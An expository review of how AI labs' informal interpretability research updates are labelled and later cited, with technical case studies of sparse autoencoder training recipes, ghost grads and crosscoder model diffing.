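# Interim research updates from frontier AI labs: how they are framed, cited and remembered

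## What a research update is, and how to check whether its status survives

A research update is a public write-up of work that an AI lab itself ranks below a full paper. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable AI models, all publish updates. Most are about interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model) or alignment (the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend). An update may report an early experiment, a failed replication, or a small finding that nobody plans to pursue.

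Authors usually state somewhere in a research update that the work is early, partial or informal. This is the work's preliminary status, and the words that express it (in a title, an opening note or the description of a website) are its status label. When other researchers cite the update, often beside finished papers, they may or may not repeat the label. A reader can check this sentence by sentence.

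### What each format guarantees

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to other researchers, usually anonymous and not chosen by the authors, and accepts or rejects it largely on their reports. Acceptance therefore means that a few competent people found the work complete and plausible enough to print. They probably did not rerun the experiments, and their approval does not make a result true. Acceptance also covers very different kinds of work. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) is an argument about how to interpret other people's experiments, and it appears in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning alongside papers that report measurements.

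A preprint is a complete article that its authors post on a public server before peer review, or instead of it. It has a fixed text, named authors and a date, so it is easy to cite, and it looks much like the reviewed version. No one besides its authors has to vouch for it.

Labs also publish articles on their own websites, and Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* is the best-known example. The interpretability team explains there that it would once have submitted its interactive articles to the online journal *Distill*, but *Distill* went on hiatus and the team decided to build web pages instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a lecture at Stanford, Joshua Batson joked that "paper" is the team's word for a "100-page interactive blog post". According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), the team prints comments alongside its papers, and some of them came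 from reviewers of early drafts. This is the closest the articles come to peer review, with the important difference that no independent editor can reject them.

A company news post is the least reliable place to check an update's status. It announces research to a wide audience and tends to leave out details, sometimes including the status label. The May 2023 update opens with two short paragraphs, the first describing its contents and the second comparing them to remarks at a lab meeting. Anthropic reproduced the first paragraph on its main company website under the heading "Abstract", put a "Read Paper" button above it, and left out the second. The page, which carries the same date as the update, makes an informal update look like a paper.

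A research update differs from a full paper in how complete the work is and how much confidence its authors claim for it. Peer review is not the dividing line, because many of the labs' full papers never went through it either. Anthropic, for example, published both of its best-known articles on sparse autoencoders (a technique explained below) on its own site, and Peng and colleagues cite them as standard references.

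A lab can label work as an update because it is unsure of the results or because the work doesn't suit a full paper. In its first progress update, Google DeepMind warned that it expected some of the contents to be wrong. In the second, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described their findings as a poor fit for a paper, though they could be quite sure of findings like that. *Hello World*, the opening post of OpenAI's alignment blog, promises work too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper, but also promises rigour. Since a narrow result may be solid, dropping the label from one loses less than dropping it from a shaky result, and a single word like "informal" does not tell the reader which kind it was.

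### Four series, 2021 to 2026

- Circuits Updates (Anthropic's interpretability team): the website dates from December 2021, and nineteen issues followed between 24 May 2023 and 30 June 2026, going by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed.
- Alignment Science Blog (Anthropic's alignment team): Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists posts up to July 2026 and gives no launch date; its oldest entries, from 2022, are full papers.
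- Progress updates (Google DeepMind's interpretability team): Nanda's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) came out on 19 April 2024 and the second in March 2025; a newer series of informal updates on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, had reached its fifth post by June 2026.
- Alignment Research Blog (OpenAI): it opened on 1 December 2025 with one introductory post and two technical ones, as Bashkansky (2025), in *Announcing*, reported that day.

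The first of these shaped the others. Google DeepMind credited Anthropic's updates as the inspiration for its own, and Anthropic's alignment team says it modeled its blog on the informal updates on the Circuits site. The link to OpenAI is looser. A commenter under Bashkansky's announcement said the company was following Anthropic's lead, but the opening post does not mention this.

A second comment there suggested that Google DeepMind open its own site for such work. A researcher from the company replied that the team mostly posts informal work directly to the forums its readers already use. In the researcher's view, a separate site mainly adds the company's branding to a post and widens its reach, whether or not the research deserves it, which is a drawback for informal work. This is a good point, and it counts against two of the three labs, because the same rough experiment looks more official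 on a company's own site than in a forum thread with objections directly underneath.

### The technical ideas the cases need

Most of the contested updates concern a few tools for looking inside language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. It then transforms those lists layer by layer to produce a score for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. For example, each token in "Golden Gate Bridge" has its own long list of activations at every layer.

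In language models, a single position in the list, called a neuron, usually doesn't stand for a single concept. Batson showed his audience a neuron that responded to computer code, some Chinese, some mathematics and a mention of Socrates' hemlock.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations in a form that people can hopefully read. Peng and colleagues set out the arithmetic. Let $x$ be the list of activations for one token. The SAE computes a second list $z$ from it, and from $z$ alone it computes a copy $\hat{x}$ of the original. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

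$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{x} - x\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term measures how far the copy is from the original. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of that push. (Some versions drop the second term and simply keep the $K$ largest entries.) The list $z$ can be far longer than $x$, as long as only a few entries are active at a time. The idea is that a library covers many concepts, but any one sentence in it touches only a few.

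Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*, which many authors call a feature. Batson's favourite example comes from a set of about 30 million latents that Anthropic fitted to one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. This latent was active when the text named the Golden Gate Bridge in English or another language, when the input was a photograph of the bridge, and when someone merely described driving from San Francisco to Marin, a trip that crosses it.

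Training doesn't force a latent to match a human concept, though. A person or another language model describes it afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it. What they find also depends on how the researchers trained the SAE. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) gives one example, in which a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9 and the assistant wrongly answers 95. An ordinary SAE, which works token by token, gave latents about digits and arithmetic, while a variant that averages the activations over the whole reply gave one related to incorrect answers in number puzzles.

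A *linear probe* is simpler. The researcher chooses the concept in advance, collects examples with and without it, and fits a set of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for one group and negative for the other. To detect harmful requests, the researcher runs the model on a few thousand harmful and harmless prompts, records the activations and fits the weights. The main difference from an SAE is that a probe needs labeled examples.

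A probe may learn the wrong thing. Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and noticed that the two differed in formatting, so a probe could have scored well by detecting, for example, whether prompts ended in brackets. They evened out the formatting but could not be sure of having caught every such difference, so they also used an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) test, in which the test data differ in kind from the training data. They trained on prompts that used certain jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into complying) and tested on jailbreaks absent from training. They also varied the innocent prompts that look harmful. Some in training asked the model to count the words in a nasty passage, while some in the OOD test asked it to repeat such a passage in capitals. A probe that relied on the wording of the training jailbreaks would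 do badly on this test.

A probe can take SAE latents as its input instead of raw activations. Peng and colleagues note that this puts the probe at a disadvantage, because the SAE's version of the activations holds less information than the original. Researchers hoped that a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns like the brackets, and so would work better out of distribution. Several of the most cited updates address whether it does.

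### The four checks

Preliminary status can disappear at several points between the lab's post and the reader of a later paper. Four checks cover them.

1. The page: does the update itself tell a reader that the work is preliminary?
2. The reference entry, meaning the line in a bibliography that gives authors, title, venue and date: does anything in it reveal the status?
3. The citing sentence, meaning the sentence in the later work that uses the update: does it, or the sentence next to it, signal that the evidence is early, partial or informal?
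4. The later record: has a correction, a replication or a full paper since changed what one should believe?

Suppose a lab posts a note titled "Early results on detecting sarcasm with a linear probe". The experiment used one model and three hundred sentences, with no out-of-distribution test, and the lab warns readers of these limits in the opening paragraph. A year later, another group writes in a paper that "linear probes have been shown to detect sarcasm" and cites the note.

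The page and the reference entry both pass, but the entry passes only because the title happens to include "Early results". If the lab had called the note "A probe for sarcasm", the entry would look like that of any other article. The citing sentence fails because "has been shown" is about as strong as a verb phrase gets in empirical work, and the passive leaves out that one team showed it once, on one model, which a reader who never turns to the bibliography has no way of knowing.

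The fourth check has several possible results. If nobody has repeated the experiment, the sentence overstates the evidence. If the lab has since published a full paper with the same finding on five models, the sentence is roughly true but cites the wrong source. If another team has found that the probe reacts to exclamation marks, the sentence is false, and a reader who follows the citation to the note won't find out unless the lab has added a correction. Each citing sentence therefore needs a date, because a "has been shown" that was careless in March may be fair by November.

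A label that appears only in the description of the whole website counts as half a pass on the first check, because readers often reach a single post from a search or a link. This matters most for the blog of Anthropic's alignment team, which is described as a place for notes and early findings but also lists full papers and hiring announcements in the same format. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* likewise has the word "informal" at the top of its front page.

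On the third check, an explicit hedge such as "preliminary evidence suggests" passes, and so does a plain description of the source as an informal note. A neutral "found that" fails, but less badly than "has been shown". Limits of scope ("in one model") get half a mark, because the reader learns that the evidence is narrow but not that its authors thought it unfinished.

Some other sentences fall outside the check. For example, Peng and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues for Google DeepMind's decision to give SAE research a lower priority. That is a fact about a team's plans, so the usual question about strength of evidence doesn't apply. Citations of a method or a dataset fall outside for the same reason. Counting any of these as failures would make the record look worse than it is.

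Each case uses about six to ten citing sentences from papers or commentary, or fewer if there aren't enough usable ones. Each sentence is dated and marked against the checks. The sample is small and not random. It favours works with freely readable text and authors who name the update explicitly, and it misses anyone who absorbed the result without citing it. Seven failures out of ten would therefore be good evidence that the label can get lost, but poor evidence of how often that happens across the literature.

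## Anthropic's Circuits Updates and the recipe for training sparse autoencoders

The Circuits Updates grew out of a thread in the journal *Distill*, where a thread was a running collection of short articles on one subject. The circuits thread ran from March 2020 to April 2021 and analyzed an image-recognition network piece by piece. When Anthropic opened its own site in December 2021, the team described the project as an attempt to do something similar for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The team kept the word "thread" although it was no longer publishing the work in a journal.

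The site published both finished and unfinished work from its first month. One entry from December 2021 is tagged "paper". Alongside it, the team posted exercises, notes on its software and a set of videos that it called very rough informal talks, and over the next year and a half it added a few "informal notes". The team was therefore already publishing small results before the first issue of Circuits Updates came out on 24 May 2023. The new format grouped several small results by different people under one title and one opening note.

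The first issue of Anthropic's Circuits Updates, from May 2023, had eight short research notes, a digest of comments on earlier papers and a reading list of other groups' work. Several of the notes deal with dictionary learning, which means finding a set of directions such that every activation is a sum of a few of them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one way to do this. The team thought SAEs were less likely than more powerful methods to find features that the model doesn't use, but found them fragile and sensitive to their training settings. Five months later the team published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a full paper that used SAEs on a one-layer model. Training them reliably on larger models took longer, and the team reported on that work in successive issues in early 2024.

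### The opening note

Every issue opens with two short paragraphs. In the first, the team calls the contents "developing ideas", some of which are strands of research it expects to publish more on, while others are minor points that will probably never become a paper. In the second, it asks readers to treat the results like those of a colleague who shares "some thoughts or preliminary experiments for a few minutes at a lab meeting".

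This status label is clear and hard to miss. Its main weakness is that the same words cover everything in the issue. In April 2024 they appeared above a job advertisement, an essay on caloric (an abandoned theory of heat that still gave useful results), a preliminary experiment on a four-layer model and a complete training recipe with default settings. Nothing marks which items are strands and which are minor points. A later reader would want to know, because probably only the strands will get a full paper that the reader can check instead. Some authors add a better label. In Anthropic's January 2024 issue, a note on an eight-layer model presents its descriptions of latents "in the spirit of a biologist's field notes", which gives a much better idea of how far to trust them.

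The comparison with a lab meeting also fails because a Circuits Update can be cited. It has authors, a date and a permanent web address, whereas people at a meeting know the speaker and can ask questions but have nothing to cite afterwards.

Anthropic may have added the lab-meeting paragraph to the first issue after publishing it. The issue has the paragraph now but, as noted earlier, Anthropic's summary page for that issue leaves it out. Either whoever prepared the summary cut the paragraph, or the team wrote it later and added it to older issues, in which case the summary preserves the original note and nobody removed a label. The team does edit old issues, as the ghost grads case below shows. The summary page for the August 2024 issue includes both paragraphs, which makes a later addition slightly more likely, but no early copy of the first issue has turned up to settle the question. The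 paragraph was probably in place by September 2024, when the August issue came out, before any of the outside papers discussed below cited the April 2024 recipe.

### Nineteen issues

The team published two issues in 2023, eight in 2024, seven in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. Issues came out monthly from July to November 2025, and the opening notes of the August and September issues begin "In these monthly updates". The phrase does not appear in the October issue. After the November issue, on how models respond to harmful content in multiple-choice questions, the team published nothing for six months. The May 2026 issue came out on 1 June.

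The issues have also become shorter. The January 2024 issue has nine research notes, while most issues since August 2025 have a single item. This is partly because the team began giving longer preliminary work its own pages in October 2024, including the note on crosscoders, a variant of the SAE trained on several layers or several models at once. A note on evaluating interpretability in the August 2024 issue names an editor beside its authors, and items have usually done so since mid-2025. This is a modest form of review, since the editor is a colleague on the same team.

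Each entry on the site's index page has a one-line description. The first six issues were all described as "A collection of small updates from the Anthropic Interpretability Team", so a reader could not find the April 2024 recipe by looking through the list. From June 2024 the descriptions name the contents. That month's line in Anthropic's feed, for example, mentions an investigation of two new kinds of SAE. Longer notes, which have their own pages, are each described as "A preliminary note". The difference matters for the first check because "preliminary" indicates how far to trust a result, while a "small" result can be perfectly solid.

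Anthropic opens the latest issue, from 30 June 2026, by asking readers not to treat it like a mature paper, but its only item summarizes a full paper on the reply-averaged SAEs described earlier and refers readers there for details. The researchers trained the new kind of SAE and an ordinary one on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from outside Anthropic, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge preferred the new latents as a complete description of a reply 77% of the time, but it identified the right reply among ten only 74% of the time with them, compared with 95% for ordinary latents. Someone who cites the issue instead of the paper would make this evidence look weaker than it is.

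### Ghost grads

For each token, an SAE gives every latent a score and sets negative scores to zero, an operation called ReLU. The resulting scores are the latents' activations. Each latent also has a *decoder vector*, a fixed list of numbers the same length as the model's activation vector. The SAE builds its copy of the model's activation vector by multiplying each decoder vector by its latent's activation and adding up the results.

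Training adjusts the SAE by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the loss. A latent with a negative score contributes nothing to the copy, so its gradient is zero. If its score is negative on every token, training stops updating it, and the latent is *dead*, though it still uses computation. The January 2024 issue mentions that in very large SAEs more than half of the latents could easily die.

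In *Towards Monosemanticity* the team had dealt with this by resampling, which means finding the dead latents from time to time and giving them fresh weights aimed at the data that the living latents copy badly. In January 2024 Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed something they thought significantly better. Their method, *ghost grads*, adds a term to the loss in these steps:

1. Compute the SAE's copy as usual, and also the residual, which is the part of the activations that the copy misses.
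2. Take the latents that have not fired for two million tokens and compute a second copy from them alone, using an exponential function in place of ReLU. An exponential is always positive and always has a gradient, so these latents can move.
3. Rescale this second copy until it is half as long as the residual.
4. Measure the squared error between the second copy and the residual.
5. Rescale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error and add it to the loss.

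The extra term trains dead latents to capture what the live ones miss. Jermyn and Templeton reported very few dead latents, often none, and results at least as good as resampling for the same number of live latents. The method took roughly twice as much computation.

Over the next three months the team took most of this back. On 23 February Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead for the first stretch of training, and added that fixing it made the results worse. In the same note, the team described its confidence in ghost grads more precisely than in the first, saying that they had helped a great deal on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones, and that nobody had a good understanding of why. On 21 March Anthropic reported that several of its earlier tricks no longer brought meaningful improvements because of bug fixes and other changes.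 The training recipe of 26 April left out both ghost grads and resampling, since fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training without either. The January and February notes now have a line at the top saying that the team's views on ghost grads have changed, with a pointer to the March issue.

Meanwhile, in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan had compared ghost grads with resampling on open models ranging from a single layer to Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters. He measured how much of the language model's performance survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, for a given average number of active latents per token (L0). Ghost grads kept latents alive and beat plain training, but in their original form they usually did worse than resampling.

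Rajamanoharan then worked out the gradients and found a likely cause. The push on each dead latent varies inversely with the number of dead latents, so a single dead latent in a large SAE receives a push orders of magnitude larger than it would if a sizeable share of the latents were dead. But the push needed to revive a latent doesn't depend on how many others are dead, so he multiplied the extra term by the fraction of latents that are dead. With 10% dead, for example, the term shrinks to a tenth. After this change, ghost grads performed about as well as resampling, with neither clearly better between 20 and 100 active latents.

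The same analysis could explain why Anthropic's bug happened to help. Treating every latent as dead at the start spreads the push across all of them, which reduces each latent's share to a more reasonable size. Rajamanoharan presents this as a conjecture, but one of his experiments fits it well. With the original formula, results improved steadily the longer he treated all latents as dead, up to 100,000 steps, while with his corrected formula the duration made almost no difference.

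He concluded that there was no compelling reason to move away from resampling. Anthropic had given up ghost grads four weeks earlier, so his test corrected a claim it no longer made. The exchange still shows the format working more or less as intended. The later record is on the page itself, and the DeepMind team introduced ghost grads as "a potential improvement on resampling", which clearly passes the third check.

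### The April 2024 recipe

The recipe has had a longer life. It appeared in Anthropic's April 2024 issue as "Update on how we train SAEs", by Tom Conerly and four colleagues. Write $z_i$ for the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ for its decoder vector. For a single token, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \, \|d_i\|_2$$

where $\|d_i\|_2$ is the ordinary length of the decoder vector. Training averages this over all the tokens in the dataset. The only difference from the basic loss given earlier is that factor of length in the penalty.

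It is there to stop a cheat. The SAE's copy depends only on the product of activation and decoder vector, so the SAE can halve an activation (by halving the weights that produce it) and double the decoder vector without changing the copy at all. A penalty on activations alone rewards this, and nothing stops the SAE from doing it again and again. Suppose a latent starts with an activation of 4 and a decoder vector of length 1:

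| Activation | Decoder length | Contribution to the copy | Plain penalty | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.04 | 100 | 4 | 0.04 | 4 |

The plain penalty falls a hundredfold, although the SAE behaves exactly as before. Every latent can lower its penalty this way, so the total ends up close to zero however many latents are active, and the penalty no longer makes the SAE sparse. The weighted penalty stays at 4 in every row.

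*Towards Monosemanticity* had already blocked this cheat by forcing every decoder vector to have length one. The two approaches allow the same solutions. If you multiply each activation in an SAE trained with the weighted penalty by the length of its decoder vector, then divide the vector by that length, every decoder vector has length one and the reconstruction and penalty are unchanged. The team does this conversion after training to keep its analysis code simple. So the new penalty can only help by making training go better, perhaps because the optimiser is free to change the lengths along the way. Conerly and his colleagues write that they believe this was their most important change since 2023, but they give no experiment that isolates its effect.

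The rest of the recipe is detailed enough to copy, with default values for the learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The team scales the data so that the average length of the activation vectors equals $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in each vector. This is meant to make a given value of λ (5 is the suggested default) mean the same thing for models of different sizes. The encoder's weights start as the transpose of the decoder's. λ rises from zero over the first 5% of training, and the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20%. The team says it has trained SAEs with several million latents this way without trouble, whereas the 2023 setup often gave higher losses, many dead latents or near-duplicate latents at large sizes.

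The update offers limited evidence for its instructions. Its table of results covers only autoencoders with 131,072 latents, trained on one-layer and four-layer models. For the four-layer model's residual stream, which carries information between layers, λ = 2 gave 82 active latents per token and kept 96% of the language model's performance, λ = 5 gave about 33 and kept about 90%, and λ = 10 gave 9 and kept 84%. The table has no results for the old recipe, so readers can't see how large the improvement was. The update acknowledges that not every decision was ablated (switched off in turn to see whether it matters). It also says that the work concentrated on lowering the loss and did not deal with the problem that a low loss isn't the ultimate goal.

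The recipe fully passes the first check, because the opening note, the title and the item's own caveats all mark the work as provisional. The recipe also had better support than the page suggests, since Anthropic used the same weighted penalty in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, its full paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, published 25 days later.

### How later papers used the recipe

Anthropic was the first to refer to the recipe. In the June 2024 issue, it tested two newer kinds of SAE and used free decoder lengths for one of them, referring readers to the April 2024 Circuits Update in the same sentence. This reference cites a method, so it falls outside the third check, but readers can tell what sort of document it cites.

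Other researchers took longer to adopt the new penalty. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), an August paper co-written by Adam Karvonen, tested SAEs on models that play chess and Othello. Its "standard" SAE is the one from *Towards Monosemanticity*, with decoder vectors fixed at length one. By December the new penalty was well established. An appendix to *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) gives both the plain sum for decoder vectors of fixed length and the weighted sum for free ones. It treats the choice as a matter of convention, which is reasonable because the two forms allow the same solutions. The paper's experiments used the fixed-length form.

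The recipe received its most formal recognition in March 2025, in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a paper peer reviewed for the International Conference on Machine Learning. *SAEBench* trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, scored them on eight measures, and cited a source for each kind. Six of the sources have named authors, and the seventh entry reads "ReLU (Anthropic Interpretability Team, 2024a)". This is almost certainly the April recipe, because Karvonen uses the same corporate name for the weighted penalty in another paper from the same month. Seven months earlier, Karvonen's experiments had credited the basic SAE to a full paper rather than a research update. The background section of *SAEBench* still uses the older definition, in which the standard SAE has normalized decoder vectors.

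This too is a citation of a method, so strictly it isn't a failure. But a baseline in a benchmark matters more than most method citations, because the other entrants are judged against it. If the April recipe had an undiscovered flaw, all six rivals would have looked better by comparison. The recipe came with a warning about untested decisions, which someone who reads only the list in *SAEBench* would not see. Thousands of training runs are a kind of test, though, and they would have shown if the method failed badly.

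*SAEBench* cites the same corporate author a second time, this time for a finding. Karvonen and colleagues write that automated scoring of latents by a language model "often struggles to differentiate between architectures", and credit "Anthropic Interpretability Team, 2024b", which is probably the August 2024 note on evaluating interpretability. The third check does apply here, and the sentence fails it because it makes a general claim in the present tense without showing that the evidence comes from an informal note.

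In the other March paper, *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) looked at whether a short final stage of training makes SAEs more faithful to the language model. He describes the basic loss, then says his experiments use "an improved sparsity penalty following Anthropic Interpretability Team (2024)". By calling the penalty "improved", he states the Anthropic team's belief as fact, so the sentence fails the third check, though mildly, since he was mainly telling readers which formula he used.

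Karvonen's text and equation both weight each activation by the L1 norm of the decoder vector, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Anthropic uses the L2 norm, the vector's ordinary length. For a decoder vector with entries 3 and 4, the L1 norm is 7 and the L2 norm is 5. Either norm stops the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging decoder vectors, because both norms grow in proportion to the vector. But among vectors of equal length, the L1 norm is smaller for those with their weight concentrated in a few entries, so a penalty that used it would favour such vectors. This may well be a slip in the write-up, with the correct version in the code, but a reader who copied the formula from the paper would get a different penalty from Anthropic's.

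*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) also mixes techniques from different updates. To train SAEs on Gemma 1 2B, a small open model from Google, it uses "Anthropic's input normalization and sparsity loss", credited to "Conerly et al., 2024". It also uses Rajamanoharan's corrected version of ghost grads, with a further change to keep the exponential from growing too large. The setup therefore combines the April recipe with a repaired version of a technique that the recipe had dropped as unnecessary. Nothing is wrong with that as engineering, but neither credit has a caveat, and "Conerly et al., 2024" looks like a citation of a finished paper.

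The result of the second check depends on how much of the title a citing author copies. The issue is called "Circuits Updates" and the item "Update on how we train SAEs", so a reference entry that gives either title includes the word "update". That is a weak signal, because an update can also be a newer version of something finished. The credit in the running text, "Anthropic Interpretability Team", is a weaker signal still, though it does show that the source comes from a company.

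The outside papers therefore all treat the recipe as a standard method rather than a remark at a lab meeting. The sample is very small, however, and two of the three outside papers that credit Anthropic's team or its authors by name have the same first author. That author built the common benchmark and had good reason to settle on one version of the basic SAE, so the pattern may reflect his habits more than the field's.

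### What replaced it

Anthropic's recipe had a known weakness, *shrinkage*, which the weighted penalty does not fix and which Anthropic lists among the things still to improve. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), from a Google DeepMind team, explains it with a simple example. Suppose an SAE has one latent, the correct strength is 1, and λ is 1. If the SAE gives the latent strength $a$, its loss is $(1-a)^2 + a$. The correct strength, $a = 1$, gives a loss of 1, but $a = 0.5$ gives the minimum loss, 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The SAE therefore learns half the true strength, even though it could copy the input perfectly, because the penalty grows with the latent's strength instead of depending only on whether the latent is active.

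Three alternatives from 2024 avoid this in different ways. Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its strength. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep the K largest activations. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a threshold, set activations below it to zero and leave those above it unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), DeepMind's paper on JumpReLU SAEs, reported that their reconstructions were at least as accurate as those of TopK SAEs and more accurate than those of Gated SAEs at the same sparsity. It invited others to repeat the test on other families of models.

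On 28 June 2024, nine weeks after publishing the recipe, Anthropic reported that Gated and TopK SAEs both did significantly better than SAEs with the standard penalty, and about equally well as each other. In January 2025 it published a new recipe that uses JumpReLU and replaces the activation in the penalty with its hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 1. With the suggested settings, the penalty is almost exactly the same for a latent of strength 10 as for one of strength 1, whereas the April penalty was ten times as large for the stronger one. The activation is still multiplied by the decoder length, as in the April recipe. The new recipe also adds a small loss term that encourages inactive latents to fire, which the team found extremely helpful against dead latents. Anthropic had used ghost grads, another added loss term, for the same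 purpose a year earlier.

The team had already tried the hyperbolic tangent on ordinary SAEs in February 2024, found that too many latents fired on too many tokens, and written that the approach no longer seemed promising. It evidently worked when combined with JumpReLU. The February item has no notice about this, though the items on ghost grads and two other tricks in the same issue do have notices. The January 2025 page is a better example of how to handle corrections. A line at the top corrects the range for the decoder's starting values from $1/n$ to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the length of the activation list. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, the mistake made the starting values 64 times too small.

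Outside the labs, the common choice seems to be BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens and lets individual tokens use more or fewer. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* recommends it as the default in a widely used training library that offers eight kinds of SAE. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a LessWrong post from outside Anthropic, assesses the January 2025 recipe favourably. But it also says that most practitioners use BatchTopK because it is much easier to train, and that DeepMind's original JumpReLU can look broken for the first billion tokens.

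On some measures the best SAE isn't the one with the lowest loss. *SAEBench* found that Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents of increasing size, did slightly worse than others on the usual trade-off between accuracy and sparsity but clearly better at keeping separate concepts apart. This justified a concern Conerly and his colleagues had raised about their own work a year earlier, that a lower loss might not mean a better SAE.

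The older kind of SAE is still in use in 2026, often with the 2023 fix of keeping decoder vectors at length one. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses a plain penalty and divides each decoder vector by its length so that the SAE can't reduce the penalty just by rescaling. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) lists decoder vectors of length one among the common choices in recent work. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) includes an SAE with the "Standard" penalty alongside TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs.

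*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) makes ReLU SAEs look much worse than that. It trained five kinds of SAE on the same activations, and the ReLU version ended up with more than 5,000 active latents per token, against 32 for TopK. That probably reflects a badly chosen λ more than the method. Anthropic's April 2024 table has between about 9 and 264 active latents. JumpReLU also came out above 5,000 in the September comparison, although the DeepMind team had found it as good as TopK at equal sparsity.

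A citation to the April 2024 recipe still leads to the original text, with all its caveats, but the page has no pointer to the June 2024 test or the January 2025 recipe. The January and February 2024 notes on ghost grads do have a pointer to later work, though few people still need those notes.

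## Crosscoders: from a preliminary note to independent tests

Later authors could follow the April 2024 recipe without accepting any particular claim about language models, but crosscoders came with one. In October 2024 Anthropic proposed that a single SAE-like network, trained on two models at once, could show which concepts belong to only one of them. Outside researchers could check this on open models, and a critical test appeared within six months.

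*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) is more fully labelled as preliminary than the monthly issues are. The page, dated 25 October 2024, starts with the words "Research Update". The team compares the contents to results at a lab meeting or internal seminar, and says the work is "not at the level of quality or rigor we hold our full papers to". They also warn that the results on comparing models are very preliminary and that the method produces many latents they don't understand. The page clearly passes the first check.

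### One set of latents for two models

Much of the October page is about layers. If researchers train a separate SAE on each layer of a model, a concept that persists through many layers will turn up in many of the SAEs. A crosscoder reads all the layers together and has a single set of latents for them. On an 18-layer model, it reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss.

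The same arrangement works for two models, such as a *base* model, which only predicts text, and the chat model that a company makes from it by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data). Researchers call this *model diffing*, after the "diff" that shows a programmer which lines of code have changed. If someone has already examined the base model, a reliable diff would let them look only at what fine-tuning added. It works like this:

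1. Run the same text through both models and record the activations $x^{\text{base}}$ and $x^{\text{chat}}$ for each token.
2. Compute one list of latent activations from both: $z = \text{ReLU}(W^{\text{base}} x^{\text{base}} + W^{\text{chat}} x^{\text{chat}} + b)$.
3. Give each latent $i$ two decoder vectors, $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{chat}}$, and use them to build a copy of each model's activations from the shared list $z$.
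4. Train the whole thing to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x^m - \hat{x}^m\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \left( \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|_2 \right)$$

where $m$ runs over the two models.

5. Compare the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. If the base vector is close to zero, the latent adds nothing to the copy of the base model, and researchers read it as belonging to the chat model alone. Similar lengths mean a shared latent.

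The penalty follows the April recipe, except that it adds the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors, one for each model. Lindsey and colleagues could instead have joined the two vectors into one long vector and used its length. Suppose a concept contributes a length of 1 to each model. With one shared latent, the penalty is 2 if the lengths are added, but only about 1.4 ($\sqrt{2}$) if the vectors are joined. With two separate latents, one per model, it is 2 either way. The joined version therefore always favours sharing. Adding the lengths penalises splitting a concept no more than sharing it, so the crosscoder can learn model-specific latents, but it can also learn false ones for concepts that both models share.

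Anthropic trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups, a large shared one and two model-specific ones with between four and five thousand latents each. The team showed a few striking examples from the model-specific groups, but said it had cherry-picked them and that most of the others were not immediately interpretable. It did not report checking whether the concepts behind the "chat-only" latents were missing from the base model.

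### Anthropic's second look

In February 2025, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, returned to the latents that nobody could interpret. It found that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. The page has the usual paragraph asking readers to treat the results like those shared at a lab meeting, and Anthropic's index lists it as a preliminary note, like the October one.

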